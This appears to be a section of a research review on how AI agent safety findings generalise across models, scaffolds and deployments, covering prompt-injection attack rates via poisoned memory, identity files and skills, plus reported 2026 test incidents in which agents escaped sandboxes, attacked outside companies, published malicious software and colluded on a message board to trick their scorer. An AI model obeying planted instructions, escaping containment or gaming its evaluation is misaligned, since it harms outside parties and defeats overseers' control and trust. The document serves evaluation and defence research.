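In these competitions, agents worked in simulated settings. For *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) instead installed OpenClaw on a Mac mini, connected it to Gmail, local files and the payment service Stripe (in test mode), and ran it on four models in turn. The researchers tried to cause 12 kinds of harm, such as emailing the owner's passport scan to a stranger or refunding customers without review.

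The researchers tested each model on 88 cases. In 76, they planted material in the agent's memory, the files that describe the agent and its owner, or a skill. In the other 12, they planted nothing. They counted an attack as successful if the agent took the harmful action without asking for confirmation, and they averaged results over five runs.

| Model | Nothing planted | Memory | Identity files | Skill: written instructions | Skill: script |
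|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 83.3% | 75.4% | 40.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 80.8% | 63.1% | 35.0% | 77.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 44.2% | 33.1% | 3.3% | 100% |

Wang, Tu and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability is "structural rather than model-specific". This is fair as a claim about whether the attacks can work, since planted material greatly raised the rate of harm for every model, but less convincing as a claim about how often they work. Written instructions in a skill succeeded 75 per cent of the time with Sonnet 4.5 and 3.3 per cent with Opus 4.6, although the rest of the agent was the same.

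The last two columns help explain when the model matters. The model reads a skill's written instructions and can refuse them. A script runs directly on the computer, usually without the model reading it, so Opus 4.6 was no safer than Sonnet 4.5 with scripts. GPT-5.4 did somewhat better because it occasionally read a script and refused to run it. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 had almost the same average rate across both kinds of skill (57.7 and 55.4 per cent), but for different reasons. An analyst who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that swapping the models would make no difference.

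The study assumes that the attacker can already reach the agent's stored files or persuade its owner to install a skill, so it doesn't measure how often attackers get that far. The rates with nothing planted come from only 60 runs per model. But *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found a similar gap between models in a different set of tests, built around legal work. With OpenClaw as the scaffold, attacks succeeded 65.0 per cent of the time on GPT-5.2, 59.1 per cent on GPT-5.4 and 12.5 per cent on Claude Opus 4.6.

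### Results for newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies. Gray Swan has repeated the Arena several times, most recently in August 2026 according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks reused from the Arena now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Gemini has therefore gone from the highest rate in the first Arena to one of the lowest, and the 8.5 per cent figure for "Gemini" applies to a model that is now two generations old.

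However, old attacks may understate the risk to new models. Gray Swan gave developers the attacks that succeeded against their own models. If a developer trains a new model to resist those attacks, the model will score better on them but may still be vulnerable to different ones. The 95 attacks that Gray Swan published are even less representative because, according to *CT0* (2026), they include only attacks that worked on open models and failed on closed ones.

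Models still differ greatly. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results that Anthropic published in July for attackers with 15 attempts per scenario.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The highest rate is about 22 times the lowest, a slightly wider gap than in the Arena. Anthropic has an interest in a test in which its own model does best, but *INFUSE* (2026) also found a wide spread among smaller models, from 8.4 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 41.9 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Haiku's resistance made it less useful, as it completed only 52.6 per cent of its users' tasks under attack, down from 75.0 per cent.

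These percentages can't be compared directly with the Arena's, which counted single attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes another Gray Swan benchmark, in which a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of cases. The figure rose to 33.6 per cent with ten attempts and 63 per cent with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time, so some scenarios must be much harder than others. The attack success rate of Opus 4.5 could be 0.5 per cent or 63 per cent, depending on the test and the number of attempts.

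The strength of the attacker matters just as much. Reflection tested Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with one fixed attack, which succeeded in 0.2 per cent of cases or fewer. Kurakin and colleagues attacked the same three models with an automated system that adapts to its target and found "remarkably low resistance". The two tests differed in other ways too. In the second, the attacker had to cause one specific action unrelated to the user's task but not necessarily harmful. Still, an analyst who had seen only the first result would have misjudged how safe these models are.

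The same caution applies to perfect scores. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if these were a random sample of the scenarios the model will meet, up to about 2 per cent of all such scenarios could be vulnerable. Willison similarly argued that a more sophisticated attacker might still get through to an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attacks.

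### Silent model updates

Users of OpenClaw choose their own model and can record which one they used, but the maker of a hosted agent can replace its model overnight without renaming the product or telling anyone. Results can differ greatly between models even when the version number changes only slightly. In Reflection's test, the fixed attack succeeded in 17.9 per cent of cases on DeepSeek V4 Flash and in none of 949 on V4.1 Flash, with the same scaffold and tasks. If a hosted agent had switched from V4 Flash to V4.1 Flash, a warning based on the old rate would have been out of date immediately.

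Newer models aren't always safer. In Anthropic's results, GPT-5.6 Sol was about as robust as GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.6 Terra, which is much cheaper to run than Sol, was noticeably worse. A company that moved its agent from GPT-5.5 to Terra to save money could truthfully announce an upgrade to GPT-5.6 while making the agent easier to attack. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) also found a large gap between Sol and Terra. An automated attacker trained on Terra succeeded within ten attempts 45.0 per cent of the time against Terra, but only 7.3 per cent of the time against Sol. That comparison somewhat exaggerates Sol's advantage, because the attacker had no training on Sol. Before its final training on Terra, it had succeeded against Terra only 6.1 per cent of the time.

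An upgrade can also raise the risk by making the model more competent. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* attributes one open model's fairly low attack success rate, 30.9 per cent, to its limited capacity for long inputs, which made it miss the planted instructions. A successor that read everything would complete more of its users' tasks, but it might also complete more of the attackers' tasks.

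Some conclusions about a product still hold after its model is updated. If an attacker hijacked an agent in March, that remains true whatever model the agent runs later. A flaw in the scaffold's code, such as OpenClaw's one-click flaw, also remains if the model plays no part in it. But a measured success rate, or a ranking against competing products, applies only to the model tested. Until somebody repeats the test, the old rate is at best a rough starting estimate for the new version.

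Some agents also switch between models from one task to the next, as OpenClaw can. Suppose an agent sends 80% of its tasks to Opus 4.6 and the rest to GPT-5.4, and attacks succeed at the same rates as in the legal tests of OpenClaw. The overall success rate would be 0.8 × 12.5% + 0.2 × 59.1% = 21.8%. More than half of the successes would come from the 20% of tasks sent to GPT-5.4, so testing the agent only on Opus 4.6 would miss most successful attacks.

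Updating the model also does not remove what an attacker planted under the old one. In the OpenClaw study, Sonnet 4.5 always saved the false long-term memories that the researchers tried to plant, while Opus 4.6 saved 75 per cent of them. Opus 4.6 acted on such memories 80 per cent of the time once they were saved. An attack carried out entirely on Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 60 per cent of the time. If the attacker had planted the memory before the owner switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the attack would succeed about 80 per cent of the time. Nobody has tested this sequence directly, but an analyst who re-examines an agent after an update should inspect its stored files as well as its new model.

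## What changes when the software around the model changes

Researchers measured the effect of the model by changing it while keeping OpenClaw's scaffold fixed. An analyst can also keep the model fixed and change the scaffold. The results depend heavily on what the testers measure. Some scaffolds make little difference on average to how models answer safety questions, but OpenClaw and a product built on it behaved very differently under attack when running the same model.

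### OpenClaw and five derivatives

In their April 2026 evaluation, Wang, Gao and colleagues ran 205 test cases on OpenClaw and its five derivatives. The cases cover the steps of a cyberattack, in 13 categories modelled on a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The categories include reconnaissance (gathering information about a target), resource development (obtaining tools for the attack), lateral movement (spreading to other machines on the network) and exfiltration (sending stolen data out).

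All six products showed substantial risk, but they differed greatly in how many attacks succeeded. The last column of the table leaves out the 43 cases of reconnaissance and discovery. Many are requests a system administrator might reasonably make, such as listing the machine's network settings, so carrying them out isn't necessarily a failure.

| Product | Model | Successes in all 205 cases | Successes in the other 162 |
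|---|---|---|---|
| MaxClaw | Not given | 33 (16%) | 12 (7%) |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 mini | 40 (20%) | 14 (9%) |
| OpenClaw | Kimi K2.5 | 50 (24%) | 24 (15%) |
| ArkClaw | Not given | 61 (30%) | 32 (20%) |
| KimiClaw | Kimi K2.5 | 84 (41%) | 50 (31%) |
| AutoClaw | GLM-4.6V | 102 (50%) | 67 (41%) |
| QClaw | Claude Sonnet 4 | 113 (55%) | 75 (46%) |

The products rank in the same order in both columns, but the gap between the safest and the least safe is wider in the second. QClaw's total is about three times MaxClaw's across all the cases and about six times MaxClaw's across the remaining 162.

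The products also had different weak points. QClaw failed 12 of 15 exfiltration cases, and no other product failed more than 3. AutoClaw was worst at privilege escalation, where an attacker gains administrator rights, with 7 failures in 10. KimiClaw failed no exfiltration cases, so an analyst who had tested only QClaw might have wrongly warned that OpenClaw derivatives readily send stolen data out.

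Wang, Gao and colleagues did not choose the six products at random, so the failure of all six doesn't give a sound estimate of the share of personal agents, or even of OpenClaw derivatives, that is at risk. If they had drawn the products at random from a large class, the result would show with 95 per cent confidence that more than about 61 per cent of that class was at risk, because a smaller share would produce six failures in a row less than 5 per cent of the time.

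The evaluation also gives success rates for seven stages of an agent's operation, such as planning and tool execution. The researchers calculated these rates by regrouping the 13 categories, so an analyst can't use them to find where in the scaffold an attack got through.

At least two of the stage figures are also wrong. The paper describes QClaw's protection during tool execution as effective because 17 of 84 attacks succeeded. Those figures match MaxClaw's exactly, while QClaw's category results add up to 47 successes, or 56 per cent, the highest rate of the six. AutoClaw's rate for the same stage omits the discovery cases, and including them raises it from 24 to 42 per cent.

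### The same model in OpenClaw and KimiClaw

Most of the differences between the six products could come from either their models or their scaffolds. OpenClaw and KimiClaw are the exception, because Wang, Gao and colleagues tested both with Kimi K2.5. The next table shows the categories where these two differed most strikingly, and two in which KimiClaw did better. The last column gives the p-value from Fisher's exact test, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two products were equally vulnerable.

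| Category | Cases | Successes in OpenClaw | Successes in KimiClaw | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral movement | 12 | 1 (8.33%) | 8 (66.67%) | 0.009 |
| Execution of malicious code | 12 | 0 | 6 (50%) | 0.014 |
| Resource development | 14 | 2 (14.29%) | 8 (57.14%) | 0.046 |
| Access to credentials | 14 | 4 (28.57%) | 2 (14.29%) | 0.65 |
| Exfiltration | 15 | 3 (20%) | 0 | 0.22 |
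| All 13 categories | 205 | 50 (24%) | 84 (41%) | Below 0.001 |

The first three differences are the largest of 13, so each is weaker evidence than it would be as the only comparison. Across 13 independent comparisons, there is nearly an even chance that at least one would have a p-value below 0.05 by luck. A common correction divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives a threshold of about 0.004, and none of the categories meets it. The difference over all 205 cases is much harder to attribute to chance, so the evidence that KimiClaw was more vulnerable overall is stronger than the evidence for any particular weakness, including lateral movement.

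Wang, Gao and colleagues attribute the gap to KimiClaw's scaffold, which they think coordinates tools more deeply, continues more readily through long tasks and is more permissive. They did not test this explanation, and their description of KimiClaw gives some reason to doubt it. KimiClaw is mainly a bridge between Moonshot's website and an installation of OpenClaw, and OpenClaw still manages the sessions and runs the commands. KimiClaw's filter for forbidden terms should also make attacks less likely to succeed. The difference might instead come from the machine that hosts KimiClaw, the programs installed on it, its settings or its version of OpenClaw.

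The size of the gap is also somewhat uncertain. The researchers do not explain how they decided whether an attack had succeeded. They report more than 1,200 interactions for 205 cases and six products, which suggests about one attempt per case on each product. That is too few to show how much the results would vary if the tests were repeated.

A further experiment could separate most of these explanations. KimiClaw also works with a local copy of OpenClaw, so a tester could send the same requests to that copy directly and through KimiClaw, many times each, with the same model, machine and tools. If the gap remained, KimiClaw's own software would be the likely cause. If it disappeared, the cause would probably be how Moonshot hosts or configures the cloud version.

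OpenClaw's results did not predict KimiClaw's well, even though the two products share a model and most of their code. In this study, 34 more attacks succeeded against Kimi K2.5 in KimiClaw than in OpenClaw. Within OpenClaw, only 10 more succeeded against Kimi K2.5 than against GPT-5.4 mini. This doesn't mean the scaffold generally matters more than the model, because these two models may be similar, and other tests of OpenClaw found much larger differences between models.

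### Scaffolds in safety benchmarks

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested the effect of scaffolds on a much larger scale. Six models answered questions from four safety benchmarks, first directly and then inside three scaffolds. The analysis covers 60,112 scored answers. The benchmarks measure social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user gives) and whether a model refuses the right requests.

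The scaffolds work as follows:

- In ReAct, the model reasons about the question, can use a simple tool, reads the result and continues for up to five rounds.
- In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the draft answer, and the first copy can revise it once.
- In map-reduce, the model splits the question into smaller ones, separate calls to the model answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

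Gringras decided in advance to treat an average difference of less than 2 percentage points as practically equivalent to no difference.

| Set-up | Safe answers | Average change | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points | −2.8 to +2.4 |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 points | −3.9 to +3.8 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points | −15.5 to +0.9 |

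ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold passed this test on average, although some individual models changed by more than 2 points. Map-reduce clearly failed it. Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the experiment's software and was also one of the models tested, which Gringras acknowledges as a conflict. When Opus is excluded from the results, map-reduce still lowers the share of safe answers by 5.6 points.

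A small average change can hide large effects in opposite directions. On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but it lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 on the same questions. An analyst who tested only Opus would have concluded that map-reduce makes models more sycophantic, and one who tested only Llama would have concluded the opposite.

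Much of the damage from map-reduce came from lost answer options. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the model usually dropped the options when it split up a question. Gringras recorded 423 of the calls that answered the smaller questions, and only 8 contained anything that looked like an option. The model therefore answered open questions in these calls, then had to match the results to the options in the final call.

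To check this explanation, Gringras put the options back and reran 200 questions on five models. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 with ordinary map-reduce and 186 with the options restored, so it recovered 91 per cent of its loss. GPT-5.2 recovered 40 per cent, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. Running these benchmarks through map-reduce will lower scores, but for some models the drop comes more from the missing options than from the model becoming less safe.

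The multi-agent scaffold changed the models' answers even though it kept the answer options. With the scaffold's critic, accuracy on the bias benchmark fell from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent when the passage accompanying a question contained the answer, and rose from 96.8 to 98.6 per cent when it did not. The criticism seems to have made models too reluctant to draw conclusions about people, even correct ones.

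A follow-up experiment changed only the wording of the review instructions, not the number of calls. The most aggressive wording reduced accuracy on the bias benchmark for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. A maker can therefore change an agent's behaviour by editing a sentence in the scaffold's instructions, without changing its code, tools or model. An analyst who records only the software version could miss such a change if the maker stores the instructions on its own servers.

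### Answers and actions

Gringras found small average effects for two scaffolds, which is compatible with the large gap between OpenClaw and KimiClaw because the two studies measured different things. Gringras's ReAct scaffold offered a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the question itself, so the worst possible outcome was a bad answer. The model used a tool in only 3,517 of the 14,441 ReAct runs with complete records.

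In the OpenClaw tests, the outcome was usually an action on a computer. Whether an agent can spread to another machine depends partly on whether the model tries, and partly on the network connections, installed programs and permissions that the rest of the system provides. Even if two scaffolds have no effect on a model's answers to safety questions, one could run a harmful command that the model outputs while the other could not, because it has no command line.

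Gringras's study supports the conclusion that adding a reasoning loop or a critic makes little average difference to these six models' scores on these benchmarks. An analyst can't infer from those averages that agents with the same model are about equally safe. Even the narrower conclusion may not hold for a particular model, so Gringras recommends testing each configuration separately.

### Generalizability theory

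With results for enough agents, an analyst can estimate how much of the variation comes from models and how much from scaffolds. One method is generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and others developed for educational and psychological tests. A pupil's exam mark depends on the pupil, the questions and the examiner. The theory divides the variation in marks into variance components, one for each source and one for each combination of sources. These components show whether more questions or more examiners would make the marks more reliable.

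In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied the method to AI agents, with models as the pupils, tasks as the questions and scaffolds as the examiners. Their main data came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of results from 29,923 runs on nine benchmarks by 54 models in 13 scaffolds.

Suppose the analyst wants to rank models. Four variance components matter:

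- σ²<sub>M</sub>, lasting differences between the models
- σ²<sub>MT</sub>, the tendency of some models to do better on particular tasks
- σ²<sub>MS</sub>, the tendency of some models to do better in particular scaffolds
- σ²<sub>e</sub>, everything else, including chance.

With t tasks and s scaffolds, the reliability of the ranking is

R = σ²<sub>M</sub> / (σ²<sub>M</sub> + σ²<sub>MT</sub>/t + σ²<sub>MS</sub>/s + σ²<sub>e</sub>/(ts)).

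R ranges from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in the models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between them. The formula omits the effect of a scaffold that helps every model equally, because that effect leaves their order unchanged.

Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms of the denominator but has no effect on the third. However many tasks the analyst adds, reliability can't rise above

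σ²<sub>M</sub> / (σ²<sub>M</sub> + σ²<sub>MS</sub>/s).

If the variance between models is 1 and the model-by-scaffold variance is 0.5, the ceiling with one scaffold is 1/1.5, or 0.67. With three scaffolds it is 1/(1 + 0.5/3), or 0.86. Reaching 0.95 would take ten scaffolds.

The next table adds invented values for the other two components, 2 for σ²<sub>MT</sub> and 3.3 for σ²<sub>e</sub>.

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability of the model ranking |
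|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.62 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 3 | 150 | 0.81 |
| 500 | 3 | 1,500 | 0.85 |

Running 50 tasks in each of three scaffolds gives a much more reliable ranking than running 500 tasks in one, with less than a third of the runs.

The analyst may instead want to rank complete systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold. If a model works especially well in one scaffold, that is a real advantage of the system, so this variation now counts as signal rather than noise. Differences between scaffolds also count as signal. Suppose the variance between scaffolds is 0.5 and the variance from scaffolds that suit particular tasks is 2. With the other values as before, 50 tasks would rank systems with a reliability of 0.93, whereas 50 tasks in one scaffold would rank models with a reliability of only 0.62.

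Hardy and colleagues found this pattern in real results. Across the nine benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed systems, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by less than 0.1. For Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

They also estimated how closely the model rankings from two scaffolds would agree if both were used to test the same models on the same tasks, with 1 meaning identical rankings. The estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, so on some benchmarks, changing the scaffold could produce a very different ranking.

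Two scaffolds with similar overall scores may also succeed on different tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimated an 84 per cent probability that, in the pooled data, success on individual tasks varied more with the scaffold than with the model. If the same is true of attacks, two products with equal attack success rates could be vulnerable to different attacks, and a fix developed for one might do little for the other.

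A deployed agent is one model in one scaffold. An analyst who tests it more thoroughly learns more about that combination but not about how the model would behave in a different scaffold. Wang, Gao and colleagues could have run 2,000 test cases on OpenClaw instead of 205 and still not have known how KimiClaw would perform. To draw conclusions beyond one product, an analyst with a fixed budget should usually test a second and third scaffold before adding more test cases.

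These reliability figures come from a leaderboard that measures whether agents complete useful tasks, and safety tests could be more or less reliable. Each benchmark also includes only two or three scaffolds, which is very few for estimating how much scaffolds vary. For Online-Mind2Web, the 95 per cent interval for agreement between scaffolds runs from 0.004 to 0.577. The figures also apply only to rankings, and Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores were substantially less reliable. This matters because a risk assessment often needs to estimate how often harm occurs, not just which agent is safer.

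Gringras calculated a similar coefficient for safety across the four benchmarks combined. The estimate was 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879. Taken at face value, this interval means an overall safety score could be anything from useless to very good for telling models apart. Gringras concludes that nobody should use such a score on its own to decide whether to deploy a model.

### The same model with a better scaffold

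A better scaffold, like a change of model, can raise the risk by making an agent more competent. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. One scaffold was ReAct, and the other two added an explicit planning step. One of those two also had a reviewer that checked progress.

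The largest gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks. That figure excludes runs affected by a software defect, and counting them as failures would halve it to 14 points. The ReAct scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 4 to 6 points. This may be due to chance, because the best of three scores will be above the worst even if the scaffolds are equally good.

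Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. But once the defective runs were removed, the more capable Anthropic models depended more on their scaffolds on the harder tasks, and the most capable one gained the most from planning. An analyst therefore shouldn't assume that differences between scaffolds will disappear as models improve.

Starace also cites Pimpale and colleagues (2025), who reported that Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33 per cent on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2 per cent with high elicitation. Elicitation is testers' effort to get the best performance from a model, which can include improving the scaffold.

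A standard scaffold is useful for comparing models because every model works under the same conditions, but a scaffold adapted to one model is a better guide to what that model can do. An analyst who wants to know whether an agent could carry out a dangerous task should therefore give more weight to results from adapted scaffolds. A model that fails in a generic scaffold might succeed in a more suitable one that nobody has built yet, and success in any scaffold shows that the model can do the task.

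### Questionnaires and agents

Many safety assessments use no agent scaffold. They describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do or which action is right. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that the answers are poor evidence of how an agent built on that model will behave.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young begin with two assumptions that the inference requires. The first is that the model's answers match its behaviour once a scaffold connects it to real tools. The second is that its behaviour in some situations is a good guide to its behaviour in others. They concentrate on the first, and give four ways in which a model answering a questionnaire differs from an agent: its inputs, its outputs, its interaction with the environment and its internal processing.

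A questionnaire gives a model different inputs from those an agent would receive in the same situation. In one example, the model works inside an AI company. A model answering the questionnaire reads in a few sentences that the company will replace it tomorrow and that it has the opportunity to copy itself secretly, and then says whether it will do so. The corresponding agent would see a workspace with messages about lunch, a cheerful email about a new model version, a fire safety policy and a folder of deployment files. It would have to work out for itself that it is about to be replaced and that it could make a copy.

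The outputs also differ. The questionnaire lets the model accept or reject one proposed action, while an agent with a computer can take many actions that nobody thought to list. An agent also sees the result of each action and can respond to it, whereas a questionnaire usually ends after one answer. A model might truthfully reject the idea of copying itself and still, as an agent, copy the folder as a routine backup before an update.

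The inference also requires a model to predict its own behaviour accurately and report that prediction honestly. A model could fail at either. It may have learned which answers people approve of without having learned to behave as those answers describe.

A test can be useful even if it differs from real life. Psychologists measure extraversion with questionnaires, although ticking a box is very different from going to a party. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept the comparison, but point out that such a questionnaire is valid only if people's answers correlate with how they behave. They think safety questionnaires lack comparable support, but concede that their own case is preliminary and that the question is ultimately empirical.

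Gringras's results give the argument some support. When five models answered the same sycophancy questions in two formats, they resisted the user's opinion 33.7 per cent of the time with multiple-choice options and 53.3 per cent without them. A program scored the first format and a language model judged the second, so the scoring may account for part of the gap. Still, a questionnaire result that depends this much on format and scoring is a weak basis for predicting what an agent will do with an email account. The small average effects of ReAct and the critic show that the answers often stay the same inside a scaffold, but not that the answers match the agent's actions.

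Researchers could test the inference directly by giving ten models a questionnaire about, say, deleting files without permission, then running each model as an agent in a dummy workspace where deleting files would be the easiest way to finish a task. If the models that gave the safest answers also deleted the fewest files, the questionnaire would be useful for ranking models, though it might not predict how often deletions occur. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment in at least one other scaffold, because the match might depend on the first one.

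## What changes with permissions, safeguards and setting

Two agents that share a model and a scaffold can still differ in their permissions and safeguards. One may be limited to reading files while the other can delete them without asking. One may run behind the filters its developer ships with the product while the other runs in a laboratory where testers have switched those filters off. An analyst who generalises from a well-known agent has to know how unusual its permissions are and under which conditions it showed the behaviour that made it well known.

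### How typical a conspicuous product is

Most agents that companies use appear to be more restricted than OpenClaw, which by default runs commands without asking for approval. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that build agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They focused on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot.

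| Feature | Share | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 surveyed systems |
| Takes fewer than 5 steps before a person intervenes | 47% | 60 surveyed systems |
| Mainly serves the organisation's own employees | 52% | 67 surveyed systems |
| Mainly serves outside customers | 40% | 67 surveyed systems |
| Follows a sequence of tasks that its developers set in advance | 80% | 20 interviewed teams |

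The interviewed teams restricted their agents because they could not otherwise make them reliable enough. One team's agent investigates software failures and writes reports for engineers, but it can't change the live system. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in an isolated environment with strict checks on the results.

OpenClaw is a poor basis for estimating how much damage a typical company agent can do, because an agent's permissions limit the damage. A hijacked agent that can only write reports can't delete anyone's files. OpenClaw is a better guide to data theft. Pan and colleagues found that 69 per cent of the surveyed systems retrieve confidential data, and common safeguards may not prevent its theft. An attack may need only three steps, such as finding a message, forwarding it and deleting the evidence, so a ten-step limit gives little protection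 and a human check after the eighth step may come too late.

The survey's percentages are uncertain. Only 60 of the 86 respondents answered the question about steps. The share of systems that stop within ten steps would fall to 48 per cent if none of the other 26 did so, and rise to 78 per cent if all of them did. The researchers also recruited many respondents through their professional networks, and teams with a successful agent were probably more willing to talk about it. Pan and colleagues offer their findings as qualitative evidence "rather than as fixed prevalence estimates". The survey closed in October 2025, before OpenClaw's first release, so it can't show how common agents of that kind have become since.

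It also counts systems, while a risk assessment may need to count users. Suppose 68 restricted agents have 500 users each and 32 highly autonomous ones have 50,000 each (these numbers are invented). Only about a third of the agents are highly autonomous, but they have 98 per cent of the users. An unusual product can therefore account for most of the harm if enough people install it.

### Break-ins during security tests

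In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. These disclosures are a useful test of generalisation because an analyst could have tried to predict the later ones from the first.

The first involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' conduct for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*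 (2026). Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board between July 7 and 13, and that they worked together for days to trick the program that scored them.

Anthropic then searched its own records. On July 30 it reported three incidents in six test runs, the earliest from April. Its longer September assessment (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth incident, from January, bringing the total to seven runs. Meta followed on August 5, according to a letter from US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) to Meta's chief executive. The letter identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Google confirmed a similar breach in September.

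| Tests | Disclosed | Incidents | How the models reached the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | July 21 | Break-in at Hugging Face | They escaped an isolated environment |
| Anthropic's, with Irregular | July 30 and September | Four, in seven runs | Testers left a connection open by mistake |
| OpenAI's, with Irregular | August 4 | A separate case | The same testing company ran the environment |
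| Meta's, with Irregular | August 5 | Break-in at one company | Testers left a connection open by mistake |

An analyst who knew only about Hugging Face in July could have correctly predicted that other models would attack outsiders if they could reach them. Predicting that other developers' agents would also break out of their test environments would have been wrong for Anthropic's and Meta's models, because the connection was already open.

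### Shared behaviour or shared arrangements

Most of these cases involve Irregular, a company that builds and runs security tests for AI developers. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a news report in which Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Google also named Irregular. Anthropic named the company in July but described the cause as a misunderstanding between the two of them. In September, Anthropic said that the same partner had built the tests in all four incidents. According to ComplexDiscovery, a spokesperson for Irregular said that Meta's incident arose from the same problem as Anthropic's. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes Irregular as saying that this was not "a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action".

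Incidents that arose from the same faulty test environment are not independent evidence about frontier models in general.

In Anthropic's cases, the model had a capture-the-flag task, an exercise in which it must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access but did not say which systems were off limits. Anthropic had also left off the safeguards it adds to released models. Few people give a personal agent such a task, so an analyst can't assume the behaviour would appear when an agent is sorting somebody's mail.

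The open connection made the incidents possible, but they also depended on how the models behaved. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had been told that everything was simulated. In September it withdrew much of that explanation. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and acted recklessly. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, had uploaded malicious software to a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it.

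Both the model and the test varied from one incident to the next, so comparing the incidents can't separate their effects. Anthropic therefore built three kinds of simulated scenario and ran the same eight released models of its own through each. In the capture-the-flag scenario, the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. In the sandbox scenario, the model could finish an ordinary programming or data task only by crossing the boundary of its isolated environment. The third scenario was a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. The table gives the share of runs in which each model did something severely harmful, tried to cross the boundary, or attacked the simulated Hugging Face.

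| Model | Capture the flag | Sandbox | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |

The first column is strong evidence that the model matters, since the rates range from 12 to 82 per cent in the same kind of scenario. The setting matters just as much. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the capture-the-flag runs. Sonnet 4.6 was one of the better models in the first scenario and the worst in the second. (Anthropic's text calls Mythos 5 the most likely to attempt an escape, but its chart gives Sonnet 4.6 the higher rate.)

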